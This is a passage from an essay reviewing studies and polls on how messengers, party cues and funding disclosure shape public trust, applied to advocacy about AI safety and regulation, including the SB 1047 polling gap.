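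By contrast, PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarises a 2025 article by Rasmus Skytte, who found that party positions in real news coverage barely change most people's policy views. Experiments often state a party's position more starkly than newspapers do. The findings can still be compatible, because a single article may have almost no effect while twenty years of coverage has a large one, though a ten-minute experiment can't test this.

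If Merkley and Stecula are right, an adjacent institution should worry about who praises it. A Democratic senator who praises an insurer's safety rules as a model could make Republicans suspicious of rules they had never heard of. Support from Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley helps for the same reason, though it could put off some Democrats.

### Naming the funder

Research on disclosure comes mostly from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012), 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the trial was described as funded by a drug company as when it was described as funded by the US government's National Institutes of Health. They gave less weight to company-funded trials even when the trials were well designed.

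A university centre that names its safety donor on every report may persuade fewer readers than one that doesn't. Drug trials are only a loose comparison, though, because a drug company profits directly when doctors believe its trial, while a foundation worried about AI has no product to sell. Readers may still be suspicious if the foundation's donors own shares in an AI company.

The doctors also learned about the funding at the same time as the results, so the study can't show whether a connection that comes out years later does more harm than one disclosed at the start. Zhang's finding about people who didn't expect the endorsement suggests that surprise makes the damage worse, but this evidence is indirect because nobody had hidden *Nature*'s endorsement.

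### Studies of AI itself

These results may not hold for AI. Climate change had divided American parties for years before most of these experiments, while opinion on AI is newer and probably easier to change in either direction. AI company executives have also warned about their own products, which oil companies rarely did. Almost all the studies above used American participants.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens one argument for keeping quiet about extinction, that discussing it draws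 attention away from other problems. Participants still worried more about the present harms, so a union or child-safety group that focuses on them starts with a more receptive audience. The experiments did not vary which institution the message came from.

Polls show whom people say they trust. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Respondents had more confidence in universities and health-care institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest than in governments or large technology companies. In a 2025 survey of about 3,100 Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. These results support using universities and independent auditors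 as messengers, but they don't show that such messengers would change people's minds. Catholics found Pope Francis more credible on climate than other Americans did, and still mostly kept their opinions.

Republicans and Democrats had similar concerns about AI in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But another Pew survey found that 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The gap probably reflects Republican control of the federal government at the time. The two parties might trust an institution more equally if it didn't change hands at elections.

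General support for regulation is also a poor guide to how a particular bill would fare. In August 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047 and found 70% in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question mentioned a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. The gap between the two results suggests that many voters had no firm opinion and might accept whichever description reached them first.
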